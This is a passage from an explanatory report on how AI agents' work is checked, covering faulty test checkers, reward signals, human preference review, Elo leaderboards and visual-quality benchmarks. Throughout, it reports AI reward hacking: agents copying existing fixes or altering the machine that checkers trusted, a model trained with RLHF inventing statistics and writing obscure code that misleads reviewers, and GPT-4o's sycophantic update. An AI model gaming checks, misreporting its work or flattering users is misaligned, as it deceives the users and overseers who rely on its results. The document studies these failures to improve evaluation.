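Some reported scores are higher than should be possible at these error rates. If a checker fails 25% of correct work, even a perfect agent should score only 75%, yet OpenAI reports a top score of 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. The same pattern appears on SWE-bench Verified, where *Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training agents, cites a score of 97.0% for Claude Opus 5. That leaves about 15 of the 500 tasks unsolved, so the model must have passed at least 67 of the 82 tasks OpenAI found flawed.

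The false rejection rate depends on the agent as well as the checker. A strong agent may have the skill to infer an unstated detail from the surrounding code, or it may reproduce the original fix from its training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. One task required a parameter called `edit_only` that was not in the request. The model's reasoning referred to a later version of the software that had introduced a parameter with that name.

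Agents also sometimes pass by finding an existing answer or influencing the check itself, instead of doing the task. According to The Decoder, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its index in June 2026 because some models had copied solutions. In an early training run for *Maco-RL*, agents recovered existing solutions in 12.33% of all runs in one environment, and these made up 42.84% of the runs that earned a reward. *Veritas*, by Zhang and colleagues, cites an exploit that scored 100% on three well-known benchmarks without solving any tasks, because the official checkers trusted results from a machine that the agent could alter.

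If a copied fix works, the pass may be correct for a user who wants the bug gone, licensing aside. It is misleading for a benchmark or a training run, because the next task may have no answer to copy. A pass obtained by interfering with the check is no use to anyone, because the work isn't done.

### When the checker is also the reward

In training, correct work receives an average reward of $1-b$ and wrong work receives $a$. The difference, $1-a-b$, is the divisor in the inverse formula. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) calls it $J$ and uses it to predict whether an agent can learn from an unreliable checker. If $J$ is above zero, the checker's errors mostly slow learning. If it is zero or below, more training won't help and may make the agent worse.

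This prediction suits random errors, such as those from a checker that gives the wrong verdict on one attempt in ten whatever the agent does. The agent can't learn to cause such errors, so they tend to average out. But errors in real tests are usually consistent, and a test with a gap will accept the same wrong program every time. If an agent finds a kind of wrong answer that passes, training makes such answers more common, and $a$ rises.

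*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of faulty checkers on small models learning to add and subtract decimals, comparing the checkers' verdicts with the true answers. When the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, the model stopped using that format and ended up about as accurate as with a perfect checker. When the checker accepted answers that were merely close, the model produced more and more of them. By about step 50, nearly all its wrong answers passed, and it stopped improving because almost everything earned the full reward. When the checker rewarded an irrelevant feature of the answer, accuracy in one case fell almost to zero, and a low error rate at the start did not rule out this collapse.

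An experiment with naturally occurring faults gave a milder result. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on 250 short Python problems, using either the original tests, about three per problem, or a larger set of roughly a hundred per problem. After 400 steps, the main model scored only 0.20 points higher on new problems when trained with the larger set, and its rate of false acceptances had not grown. Zhang's review found that about half of the rewarded false acceptances were real bugs, so the small difference does not mean the original tests were sound.

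The two experiments' results may differ because one fault applies more widely than the other. In the arithmetic experiment, one habit could earn a false pass on every problem, whereas a gap in the tests for one Python problem helps only with that problem, so the agent has little to learn from it. If so, the most worrying errors are those an agent can reuse across tasks, such as the copied solutions in the *Maco-RL* run. Zhang's models were also small and trained briefly, so a larger model might still learn to exploit ordinary gaps.

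When false rejections depend on arbitrary details, they can slow training and also reward the model for matching those details rather than fixing the problem. In one SWE-Gym task, the request was to start warning users about an outdated kind of input, but it didn't specify the wording. The hidden test required the exact sentence that the original developers had written. In one round of training, all eight attempts added a warning. Two reproduced the original sentence and passed, while four others failed only because of the wording.

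Zhang, Xu and colleagues measured the effect of flawed tasks by training the same model on original and audited tasks, matched in number and difficulty. The model trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on a revised SWE-Bench Pro. Dropping the tasks that the model never solved, a common shortcut, brought no such gain. When all eight attempts at a task fail, the model has no difference in outcomes to learn from, so those tasks waste computing time but barely mislead it. The model is misled by flawed tasks that it sometimes passes, which the shortcut keeps.

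### Protected tests, hidden tests and repaired tasks

The simplest defence against unearned passes is to keep the check out of the agent's reach. The *Maco-RL* team removed the copied solutions it had identified and protected the test files from changes. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the benchmark with 642 tasks, goes further. It lets the agent's machine connect only to the model and tests every patch again in a clean container, so changes outside the patch do not count.

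Under these rules, the best agents resolve up to 99.4% of the tasks, so the checker can have falsely rejected very little of their work. The network restriction makes it unlikely that they scored this high by copying from the internet. The score doesn't rule out false acceptances, though, since a checker that passed everything would produce a score of 100%.

Hiding the tests stops an agent from writing code that satisfies only the cases it can see. But it also makes an unfair test worse, because the agent can't discover that the test requires two spaces or a particular function name. Hidden tests are therefore fair only if the description and the existing code together contain everything the tests require.

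Zhang, Xu and colleagues repaired SWE-Gym tasks by adding the missing requirements to their descriptions, and almost always left the tests alone. They accepted a repair only if two models detected no leak of the solution and the task then passed the full audit. Only 184 of 588 attempts succeeded, and they removed the tasks they couldn't repair. SWE-Bench Pro already had requirements written by people, but OpenAI still judged about 30% of its tasks to be broken, so adding requirements without testing the result isn't enough.

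Preventing wrong work from passing is harder. Zhang, Xu and colleagues turned the programs that had exposed wrong patches into 493 new tests. In a sample of patches from training, these tests caught only a quarter of the wrong patches that had been accepted. Training with the new tests did not detectably change scores on other benchmarks, but those benchmarks also accept wrong patches, so they might not show an improvement.

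A full audit takes a lot of work, but a first pass can take little. Claude and GPT rated the SWE-Gym tests without running any code. Claude's ratings matched the final verdict on 91% of the tasks, and GPT's matched on 95%. These ratings are accurate enough to decide which tests to examine first, but changing a test based on a rating alone is riskier, since the rating would be wrong on 5% to 9% of tasks.

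## How does human preference review work, and how reliable is it?

The clinic's manager needs a person to judge whether the new page looks trustworthy, because no checker can determine that. The reliability of that judgment depends on the question the person answers and how much of the work they can see.

### Forms of review

In the simplest form of review, a person accepts or rejects the work, as when a manager publishes a page or sends it back. A rating also records how good the work is, but people use scales differently, so one reviewer's four may be another's three. A pairwise comparison avoids this problem because the reviewer only has to pick the better of two results. However, it doesn't establish whether either result completes the task, since both pages may be fit to publish, or neither may be.

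People also show what they think of the work by keeping, editing or undoing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes small pre-release tests that track users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two answers, and usage patterns. Such signals take users little or no time to give, but they are hard to interpret. The clinic may keep the page because nobody has tried the form yet, or undo a change because the clinic has a new logo. An edit is more informative because it shows which part the person wanted to be different.

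### Is a user's reply environment feedback?

A user's reply reaches an agent in the same way as a test result or an error. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains agents while people use them and treats whatever follows an agent's action as a "next-state signal", regardless of its source. A model judge reads the action and the signal several times, voting +1, −1 or 0 each time, and the majority vote becomes the reward. A passing test or a user who writes "that worked" counts in the agent's favour, while a user who has to ask again counts against it. If the reply contains a correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the judge also turns it into a hint, and training moves the agent towards what it would have written if it had seen the hint.

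This is convenient for training, but a label that records the judge source has to separate the two. A reply usually expresses a person's judgement or preference, such as "The colours feel cold", so its source is human even though the agent observes it like any other output. The exception is a reply that reports a fact, such as "I pressed Submit and nothing happened". This is an observation about the environment, and someone can confirm it by checking the database. It therefore makes more sense to sort replies by their content than by how the agent receives them.

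Replies can also mislead, because a second request may mean either that the first answer was poor or that the user has had a new idea. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on personal agents, the model adapted to each user's preferences within about 10.3 sessions, but the users were simulated. The result is therefore little evidence of how often the judge would misinterpret real people's replies.

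### From comparisons to scores

Leaderboards turn many pairwise comparisons into one score per agent, usually with the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each agent a rating $R$ and predicts that agent A will beat agent B with probability

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}.$$

A program then finds the ratings that make the observed wins and losses most probable. Two agents that were never matched directly can still be compared through shared opponents. The number 400 is a convention from chess, where such scores are called Elo ratings.

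If one agent leads another by 70 points, its odds of winning a comparison are $10^{70/400}$, or about 1.5 to 1. It should therefore win about 60% of comparisons and lose about 40%, which is more losses than many leaderboard readers would guess.

A lead of almost this size appeared in November 2026 on AA-3D, a benchmark in which people rate interactive 3D scenes. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) reported scores of 1,271 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 1,204 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. On the usual scale, that 67-point lead predicts a win in just under 60% of comparisons. The 95% confidence intervals were 1,246 to 1,297 for Fable 5.2 and 1,176 to 1,232 for Sonnet 5.5. If the two errors are independent, the 95% interval for the lead is about 29 to 105 points, or a win rate of 54% to 65%. A week later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence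 Index* (2026) reported 1,318 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which predicts that it would beat Fable 5.2 about 57% of the time.

The predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every agent's rating would not change them. This means no rating corresponds to finished or acceptable work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, applied a fixed standard instead. Six models, including those two, attempted real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. These tasks were different from building 3D scenes, so the results don't conflict with the ratings, but a reader could not have predicted them from a model's first place on a leaderboard.

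A single rating also hides how reviewers' opinions are split. A 60% win rate could mean that every reviewer slightly favours A, or that 60% of reviewers strongly prefer A and the rest strongly prefer B. In the second case, a client who shares the minority's preference would be better served by B, despite A's higher rating.

### GDPval: experts compare professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI built to measure performance on paid professional work, is probably the most careful large use of pairwise comparison. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing, editing and industrial engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable such as a slide deck, spreadsheet or design file. A typical task takes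 an expert about seven hours.

For a public subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation received the request and files and ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables, one of which was the human professional's. The team ran each model three times on every task and had three experts grade each result, or 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model took at least about 2,000 hours of expert time.

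At launch, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, whose work the experts judged as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reports rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

These appear to be the latest published comparisons with professionals. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) listed Elo ratings from GDPval-AA v2, a version of GDPval run by Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5 had 1,759.6 points and GPT-5.6 Sol had 1,747.8, a gap that corresponds to a 52% win rate for Claude Fable 5. Those ratings rank the models but don't show how often a model matches a professional. According to an October 2026 EconoTimes article, OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra included no GDPval score. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped its version from its main index in the same month.

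The "wins or ties" measure gives full credit for a tie. If reviewers called a tie in a fifth of comparisons between two equally good professionals, each would score 60% rather than 50%. A score of 84.9% is far above that, but it doesn't mean that clients could use 84.9% of the work as delivered, or that the rest was useless.

A deliverable can lose a comparison without failing the task. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate a sample of GPT-5's deliverables that had lost to the human version. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", a rating for work such as a wrong diagnosis. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". In 23% of the ratings, the new expert thought the model's work was better than the human's.

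The experts cited both accuracy and presentation as reasons for their choices. GPT-5 did best on following instructions and calculating correctly, and lost mainly because of formatting. Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for layout and appearance. When the team prompted GPT-5 to render its files as images and inspect them, the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the model's win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The prompt also asked for correct and concise work, so formatting may not explain the whole gain. Clean formatting is part of making a good slide deck, but an evaluator who sees only the win rate can't tell whether a new model reasons better or lays out its slides better.

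### How much do reviewers agree?

To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues scored each expert's choice as 1 for the model's work, 0 for the human's and 0.5 for a tie. For two experts with scores $H_1$ and $H_2$ on the same deliverable, agreement is the average of

$$1 - |H_1 - H_2|.$$

Opposite choices count as 0, identical choices as 1, and a tie against a choice as 0.5. The average was 70.8%.

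That sounds high until one asks what guessing would achieve. Two reviewers who toss coins agree half the time. The usual correction compares the observed agreement $A$ with the agreement expected by chance, $A_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{A - A_e}{1 - A_e}.$$

The result is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. With $A_e = 0.5$, the 70.8% agreement among GDPval's experts becomes about 0.42, which is less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

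Chance agreement also rises when one side usually wins. GPT-4o, the weakest model in the study, had a win rate of 12.5%. Leaving ties aside, two reviewers who ignored the work and picked the human version seven times in eight would agree on 78% of deliverables. The experts agreed most about the weakest models. Patwardhan and colleagues attribute this to the larger gap in quality, which is plausible, but raw agreement would have risen anyway. They considered kappa and similar statistics a poor fit for scores with a middle value, but weighted kappa handles ordered scores and would have made the 70.8% easier to interpret.

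Agreement also gives a rough estimate of how reliable one reviewer is. Suppose every comparison has a right answer, reviewers never call a tie, and each is independently right with probability $r$. Two reviewers would agree with probability $r^2 + (1-r)^2$. Setting this to 0.708 gives $r$ of about 0.82, and a majority of three such reviewers would be right about 92% of the time.

Adding reviewers does not always make the verdict more reliable. If reviewers disagree because they want different things, a larger panel shows which preference is more common, not which is correct. If they all miss the same defect, their unanimous vote is no more reliable than one reviewer's.

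### Developers judge code

Programs are a good test of human judgement because a machine can determine which of two programs is better on some qualities. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, which introduced the CodeFavor method, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) had 18 software developers compare pairs of short programs. One program in each pair was known to be better because it passed tests that the other failed, needed fewer processor instructions, or lacked a weakness that a security scanner had found in the other. Three developers judged each pair, and the majority decided. Each developer spent an average of 7.8 minutes on a pair, so each verdict took an average of 23.4 minutes of human time.

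The majority scored 84.9% on correctness, 74.9% on efficiency and 59.7% on security. This is the basis for the paper's statement that 15.1% to 40.3% of tasks remained unsolved. The scores give half credit when the developers had no preference, however, and the published ranges make it possible to separate those cases:

| Quality | Score | No preference | Right when they chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 84.9% | 19% | 93% |
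| Efficiency | 74.9% | 11% | 78% |
| Security | 59.7% | 74% | 87% |

The developers made different mistakes when judging efficiency and security. They usually chose one program as more efficient, but more than a fifth of the time they chose the slower one. They judged about three quarters of the pairs equally secure, although one program in each pair had a weakness that the scanner could detect.

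Those ties don't seem to be admissions of doubt, since no developer reported low confidence in any category. Developers reported very high confidence more often for security (19.2% of the time) than for efficiency (11.3%). Their notes suggest that correctness was easier to judge because they could try a program by hand, whereas judging its speed or security takes specialist knowledge. A reviewer who can't see a defect has no reason to feel unsure about it, so an "uncertain" label based on reported confidence would be missing in the cases that need it.

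These pairs were also easier to judge than real ones, since the researchers left out any without a clear winner. For a separate set, they asked the developers only which program they would use. Of 309 tasks, 145 produced a pair on which the three votes did not conflict. Three random votes would be unanimous a quarter of the time, so the developers did share some preferences, but more than half the tasks produced no common verdict.

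### When an agent learns to win approval

In the errors described so far, reviewers misjudged work that nobody had designed to fool them, but training can teach an agent to fool them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind the simulated robot's backflip, the reward comes from a model of people's judgements. If people sometimes approve wrong answers, training reinforces whatever made those answers look right.

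*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect on two models, both very small by current standards. One answered questions about a long passage and argued for its answer, and reviewers had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. The other wrote programs, which reviewers had ten minutes to judge and could run on their own test cases. Reviewers didn't know whether an answer came from before or after the training, and they were paid more for correct verdicts.

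Approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points after training, while correctness barely changed. The false acceptance rate for programs rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. For questions, it rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model based on judgements of similar arguments, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with one based on general chatbot preferences. With the first reward model, reviewers were wrong about 58.5% of all answers after training, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

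The trained models were better at what reviewers check. Their arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and included invented statistics or quotations. Their wrong programs often passed all three to five test cases that a reviewer wrote, whereas before training they had typically failed the first. The programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions. Reviewers spent slightly longer on them, 558 seconds against 540, and still made more mistakes.

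For the programming task, Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts to train on, so they instead rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. They chose this reward because reviewers in a pilot had written only 2.4 simple tests per program. This half of the experiment is therefore partly another case of weak tests, but the programs also got past the reviewers' own tests. When the team rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the problem came from the reward rather than from training itself.

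Length and tone can have a similar effect without special training. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long-winded. In another study they cite, a model trained on upvotes from a question-and-answer site learned to write longer and worse answers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, the same weakness appeared in ChatGPT, which millions of people were using. An OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the rollout on April 25 and began withdrawing the update three days later.

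Before the release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations generally looked good, though none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Users in a small live test seemed to like the new model, but some of the company's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users and later called this the wrong decision.

The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The company did not establish how much each change contributed, so the episode does not prove that the clicks caused the problem. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the mistake more generally to too much focus on short-term feedback.

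People were judging the model on both sides of this decision, so human review as a whole didn't fail. The users reacted to answers they had just received, while the testers compared the model's general behaviour with what the company wanted from it. A click made right after an answer can't reflect what happens when the user acts on the advice. This problem is worse for agents that do tasks, because a customer may thank the agent for a refund that never arrives. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release over testers' doubts, even when live tests look good, and to giving long-term satisfaction more weight.

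### Making reviews more reliable

The easiest remedy is blinding, which means hiding which agent produced each result so that its reputation can't sway reviewers. Shuffling the order of the results prevents a habit of choosing the first from favouring one agent. Complete blinding is hard, though. GDPval removed model names from the files, but OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. Blinded reviewers can also still be swayed by how polished the work is. Liu and colleagues deleted the comments from programs when judging correctness, speed and security, because a confident comment can make faulty code seem correct.

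Expert reviewers help most when their expertise matches the likely defect. The developers in the code study were competent programmers but lacked security knowledge. A designer could judge the layout of the clinic's page, but someone who knows the rules on patient data should check the form. Experts still disagree, as GDPval shows, so more than one should judge important cases.

Human review also takes time, which limits how much work an agent can save. In GDPval, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt for the first time. Even an instant and flawless agent would make an expert only about 3.7 times faster if the expert reviewed everything. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that trying GPT-5 once, and redoing the work when it fell short, would make an expert just 1.12 times faster. With GPT-4o, the expert would have been slower than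 working without the model. Shorter reviews would improve these figures, but the figures would not account for the errors those reviews missed.

Reviewers who can run the work can find defects that a screenshot or summary hides, if they try the right cases. The reviewers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues could run every program, but most of their tests were too simple to expose the fault. It would help to give reviewers a short list of cases to try and the results of any automatic checks. For example, the clinic's manager could fill in the form on a phone, leave out a required field, and then see the stored record.

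## How should visual quality be judged?

A person should judge whether the clinic's page looks trustworthy, but a program can find many simpler faults, such as a heading that covers the phone number or text too pale to read. Reviewers then have more time for the qualities a program can't measure.

### What can a program check?

A checker can open the page in a browser, set the window to the width of a phone, and read the position and size of every element. If two blocks of text occupy the same area, they overlap. If an element extends past the right edge, patients will have to scroll sideways to see it. A blank screenshot shows that the page didn't render.

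Contrast between text and background has a standard measure too. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines define it as

$$\frac{L_1 + 0.05}{L_2 + 0.05},$$

where $L_1$ is the luminance of the lighter colour and $L_2$ that of the darker one, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Black text on a white page has a ratio of 21, and the usual minimum for ordinary text is 4.5. The calculation is simple on a plain background and harder over a photograph, where the ratio changes from letter to letter.

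These checks catch faults that would bother almost anyone, but a page can pass all of them and still look like a scam. They can also reject good work. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, asked coding agents for an animated concert poster whose text overlaps or interacts with the scene. A rule against overlapping elements would penalise an agent for following that brief.

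A program can check other parts of the same brief. The poster must show the band's name, the venue and the date exactly as given, and must load nothing from outside its own file. It must also loop without a visible jump, which a program could test by comparing the last frame with the first. The brief also asks for the band's name to anchor the composition. A program could confirm that the name is the largest text, but not that the composition works or that the poster is "something I'd actually put on a wall".

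### Matching a reference design

A client can remove much of the uncertainty about visual quality by supplying a picture of the page they want. The reviewer then checks whether the result matches the picture, which is easier than deciding whether it is attractive, because people with different tastes can usually agree that a button is in the wrong place or the wrong shade of green.

*InfiniteWeb* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to judge visual quality. The system generates working websites for other agents to practise on, each based on a reference design. GPT-5 was given the reference and full-page screenshots of two sites, one from InfiniteWeb and one from a coding tool, and chose the site closer to the reference in layout, colours, typography, arrangement and overall style. It chose InfiniteWeb's site in 69.3% of comparisons with Codex, 84.2% with Bolt.diy and 85.4% with Claude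 Code.

People then judged a random sample of 100 comparisons and agreed with GPT-5 in 91% of them. Most disagreements involved two sites that were both fairly close to the reference.

Some of that agreement would have occurred by chance, because InfiniteWeb won so often. If people and GPT-5 had each picked InfiniteWeb's site 80% of the time without looking, they would have agreed on 68% of comparisons. Leaving ties aside, 91% agreement therefore gives a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of about 0.72. Kappa for GDPval's experts was roughly 0.42, but they were judging whole pieces of professional work and had no picture to compare them with.

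The result covers only resemblance between still images, which can't show whether a menu opens, for example. The references were screenshots of pages sampled from Common Crawl, a large archive of the public web, so a site could match its reference closely and still be badly designed. GPT-5 both built and judged all the sites. That wouldn't obviously bias it toward one tool over another, but it might have missed faults that its own designs share.

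A reference is most useful when the client chooses it. If the clinic asks for a page that matches its printed brochure, resemblance is part of the goal and it is fair to measure it. But if the clinic asks only for a trustworthy page and a developer picks the reference, a high score means that the page resembles the developer's idea of trustworthy, which may differ from the patients' idea.

### How VisualBench compares results

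Many visual requests come without a reference. To study them, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues built VisualBench, a set of 18 tasks: five 3D projects, four games, two animated weather scenes, two office applications, two vector-graphics tasks, a data explorer, a terminal dashboard and a series of generated artworks.

Most tasks combine function and appearance. The data explorer, for example, covers about 5,500 messy sales records. It must list every row it leaves out and why, and show a missing value as a gap in the line instead of a zero. A program could check both requirements. The page must also help an analyst see how online and retail sales have shifted in each region, and the agent has to decide which charts would do that.

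The raters compared two results that the same model had produced for the same task. In one run, the agent had worked as usual, and in the other it had received some form of extra checking. The raters didn't know which was which, and the interface randomised which side each result appeared on. They could play the games, drag the 3D objects and type into the spreadsheet.

Each task comes with a short list of things for raters to try. They usually start by checking whether the result is the right kind of thing, such as a real spreadsheet with a formula bar. If it isn't, the later items don't count. Some items test a vague quality with a small experiment. For the data explorer, raters give themselves two minutes to find the region where the balance of online and retail sales shifted most. Whether they find it is better evidence of the chart's clarity than their general impression.

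The raters then chose one of four buttons: A, B, a tie, or both fail. A tie meant that both results worked and the rater couldn't tell them apart in quality. "Both fail" meant that neither result was a meaningful attempt, as with two blank pages. Without that button, two excellent posters and two blank ones could produce the same verdict. But the bar for a meaningful attempt is very low. Even a game that barely works counts, so a win on VisualBench doesn't mean that the result was good enough to use.

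The main score is net preference, normally the share of comparisons won minus the share lost:

$$\text{net preference} = 100 \times \frac{W - L}{N}.$$

Here $W$ is the number of wins for the runs with extra checking, $L$ is the number of losses and $N$ is the number of comparisons. In 100 comparisons, 50 wins, 24 ties and 26 losses give a net preference of +24. So do 24 wins, 76 ties and no losses, although in that case the extra checking never made the result worse. Readers need the number of ties to distinguish these cases.

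### Self-checks and independent review

The same study also included coding tasks from Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, so it can show whether a method that improves code also improves visual work. The simplest method was an instruction at the start to run the finished work, look at anything a person would look at, and fix whatever was wrong. In other methods, the agent received a reminder after each edit or, near the end of the run, a request to recheck its work.

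The last method was independent review. A critic, a separate model with no memory of doing the work, read the brief, tried out the result and sent its findings back to the agent for repair. In some versions the critic saw only the agent's changes, and in others it also saw the trajectory. On VisualBench, some critics also had to inspect the result visually.

| Method | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | VisualBench | VisualBench without Qwen3.8-Max |
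|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction at the start | +3.3 | +3.9 | −3.2 | −3.5 |
| Reminder after each edit | +5.4 | −0.3 | −3.2 | −4.3 |
| Request to recheck near the end | +4.8 | +4.1 | +2.7 | +2.2 |
| Critic sees changes | +5.9 to +6.9 | +5.1 to +6.6 | +21.2 | +11.0 |
| Critic sees changes, visual inspection required | – | – | +23.8 | +12.7 |
| Critic sees trajectory | +8.4 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.1 | +13.2 | +3.6 |
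| Critic sees trajectory, visual inspection required | – | – | +21.6 | +9.8 |

The coding columns show the change in the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over seven models. The VisualBench columns show net preference, so a +5 there isn't equivalent to a +5 in a coding column. The last column shows the average for the six models other than Qwen3.8-Max.

The instruction to self-check helped on both coding benchmarks but not on visual work, where its net preference of −3.2 is too small to show that it did harm. With seven models, 18 tasks and two runs of each, there are about 252 comparisons per method, and the standard error of a method's net preference could be as high as 6 points. For a single model it could be about 17 points, so GLM-5.2's −8.3 and DeepSeek V4-Flash's +5.6 are weak evidence of an effect on either model.

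One plausible reason for the contrast is that code often gives an agent something definite to react to, such as an error message or a wrong number. A dull composition produces no error, so the agent has to find fault with its own design. Another is that some of the models couldn't see images and relied on a tool that described the rendered page in words. The study didn't test either explanation.

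Independent review did much better, but one model accounts for a large part of the average gain. Qwen3.8-Max had net preferences between +71.1 and +92.0 with the four kinds of review, while the other six models ranged from −6.5 to +27.4. Without Qwen3.8-Max, the average gain falls by roughly half or more. A score of +92 means the reviewed version won nearly every time, which suggests this model's usual output had some obvious fault that a critic could spot. The three self-checking methods didn't fix it, leaving the model's scores between −1.4 and +4.3.

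The evidence still suggests that review helps other models. When the critic saw only the changes, the result was positive for all seven models, both with and without required visual inspection. If review made no difference, the chance of seven positive results would be about 1 in 128, the same as getting seven heads in seven coin flips.

The evidence is less clear on what the critic should see. On VisualBench, critics that saw only the changes did better than those that also saw the trajectory. Reading an agent's account of its work might lead a critic to miss the same problems the agent missed, but seeing the trajectory helped on Terminal-Bench. The differences on VisualBench are also small when Qwen3.8-Max is excluded.

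The gains also don't show that the reviewed results looked better. Raters gave one verdict on function and appearance together, and their instructions were not to let polish outweigh missing features unless appearance was the point of the task. A critic could have won a comparison by getting a broken undo button repaired, without improving the design. Separate votes on function and appearance would have shown which improved.

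The raters came from an internal company data team. They could notice a broken control as well as anyone, but they weren't necessarily the analysts, players or concert-goers who would use the results. VisualBench is also weighted towards showpieces such as storms, games and 3D scenes. A good design for a clinic's sign-up page might be one that nobody notices, so the benchmark's results may not carry over to pages like that.

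### Public votes

Public arenas get judgements from many more people. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models each build a web page, and the visitor votes for one. The arena then turns the votes into ratings, usually with the Bradley-Terry model. One advantage is that the voter wrote the request and knows what they meant by it. But voters have no checklist like VisualBench's, and many will never use the page they choose. They may therefore give more weight to a striking first screen than to whether a form saves its data.

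Small gaps in these rankings mean little. EconoTimes reported that Claude Opus 5.5 was two points behind Claude Sonnet 5.5 in the AA-3D ranking, which uses 55 tasks. With that gap, Sonnet 5.5 would be expected to win 50.3% of comparisons between the two. Anyone choosing between them for a design job would learn more from looking at a few samples of each.

### Would a client accept the work?

A vote between two pages doesn't show whether a client would pay for either. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, addresses this with 240 freelance projects in fields such as graphic design, architecture, video, audio and web development. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The index leaves out projects that need direct contact with the client, so it can't measure how well an agent learns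 what a client wants through back-and-forth, as designers often do.

Three evaluators independently compare the agent's work with the professional's. Each decides whether the agent's work satisfies the brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept it, and scores it 1 for failing this standard, 2 for meeting it or 3 for exceeding it. The majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that score 2 or 3.

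Asking about a reasonable client discourages evaluators from applying their own taste. It also makes the verdict a prediction, because the actual client never sees the agent's work. Comparing that work with a professional's may also make the test stricter than real life, since some clients would accept a slightly weaker logo, especially if it cost less.

Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement among the evaluators, but this is weak evidence that people would agree on work good enough to argue over. When the index came out, the best agent had an automation rate of only 2.5%. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of the work at random would agree about 95% of the time, because they would both reject nearly everything.

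The index also uses pairwise comparisons between agents. Evaluators judge which result is closer to completing the project and which has the higher overall quality, then combine these judgments into one preference. Unlike most Elo rankings, the scale has a fixed point. The professional's work is always rated 1,000, so a rating near 1,000 means work roughly on a par with the professional's.

In an analysis of failed projects, 45.6% had poor quality, including work that looked childish or amateurish. Work was incomplete in 35.7%, with problems such as missing files or a video that stopped early. Corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files affected 17.6%, and 14.8% had inconsistencies, such as a house that changed between views. The shares add up to more than 100% because a project can fail in several ways. A program could catch many of the missing, truncated and corrupt files before a person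 reviewed the work, but it would help much less with poor quality, the most common problem.

The agents have improved quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, the rate was 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) takes the November figures from Anthropic's published comparisons. With 240 projects, the margin of error on 41.3% is about ±6 percentage points, much smaller than Fable 5.2's lead. The half-point gap between the other two is negligible.

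The rise reflects changes to the tests as well as better models. The original tests allowed $30 per project, while the later ones allowed $50 for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 and $150 for Fable 5. The later tests also gave agents a desktop with more than 30 professional applications and added a critic that opened the files and checked them against the brief, after which the agent revised its work. The Center for AI Safety found the critic useful because agents tended to be too optimistic about their own output. That fits the VisualBench results, although the center doesn't report how much the critic helped.

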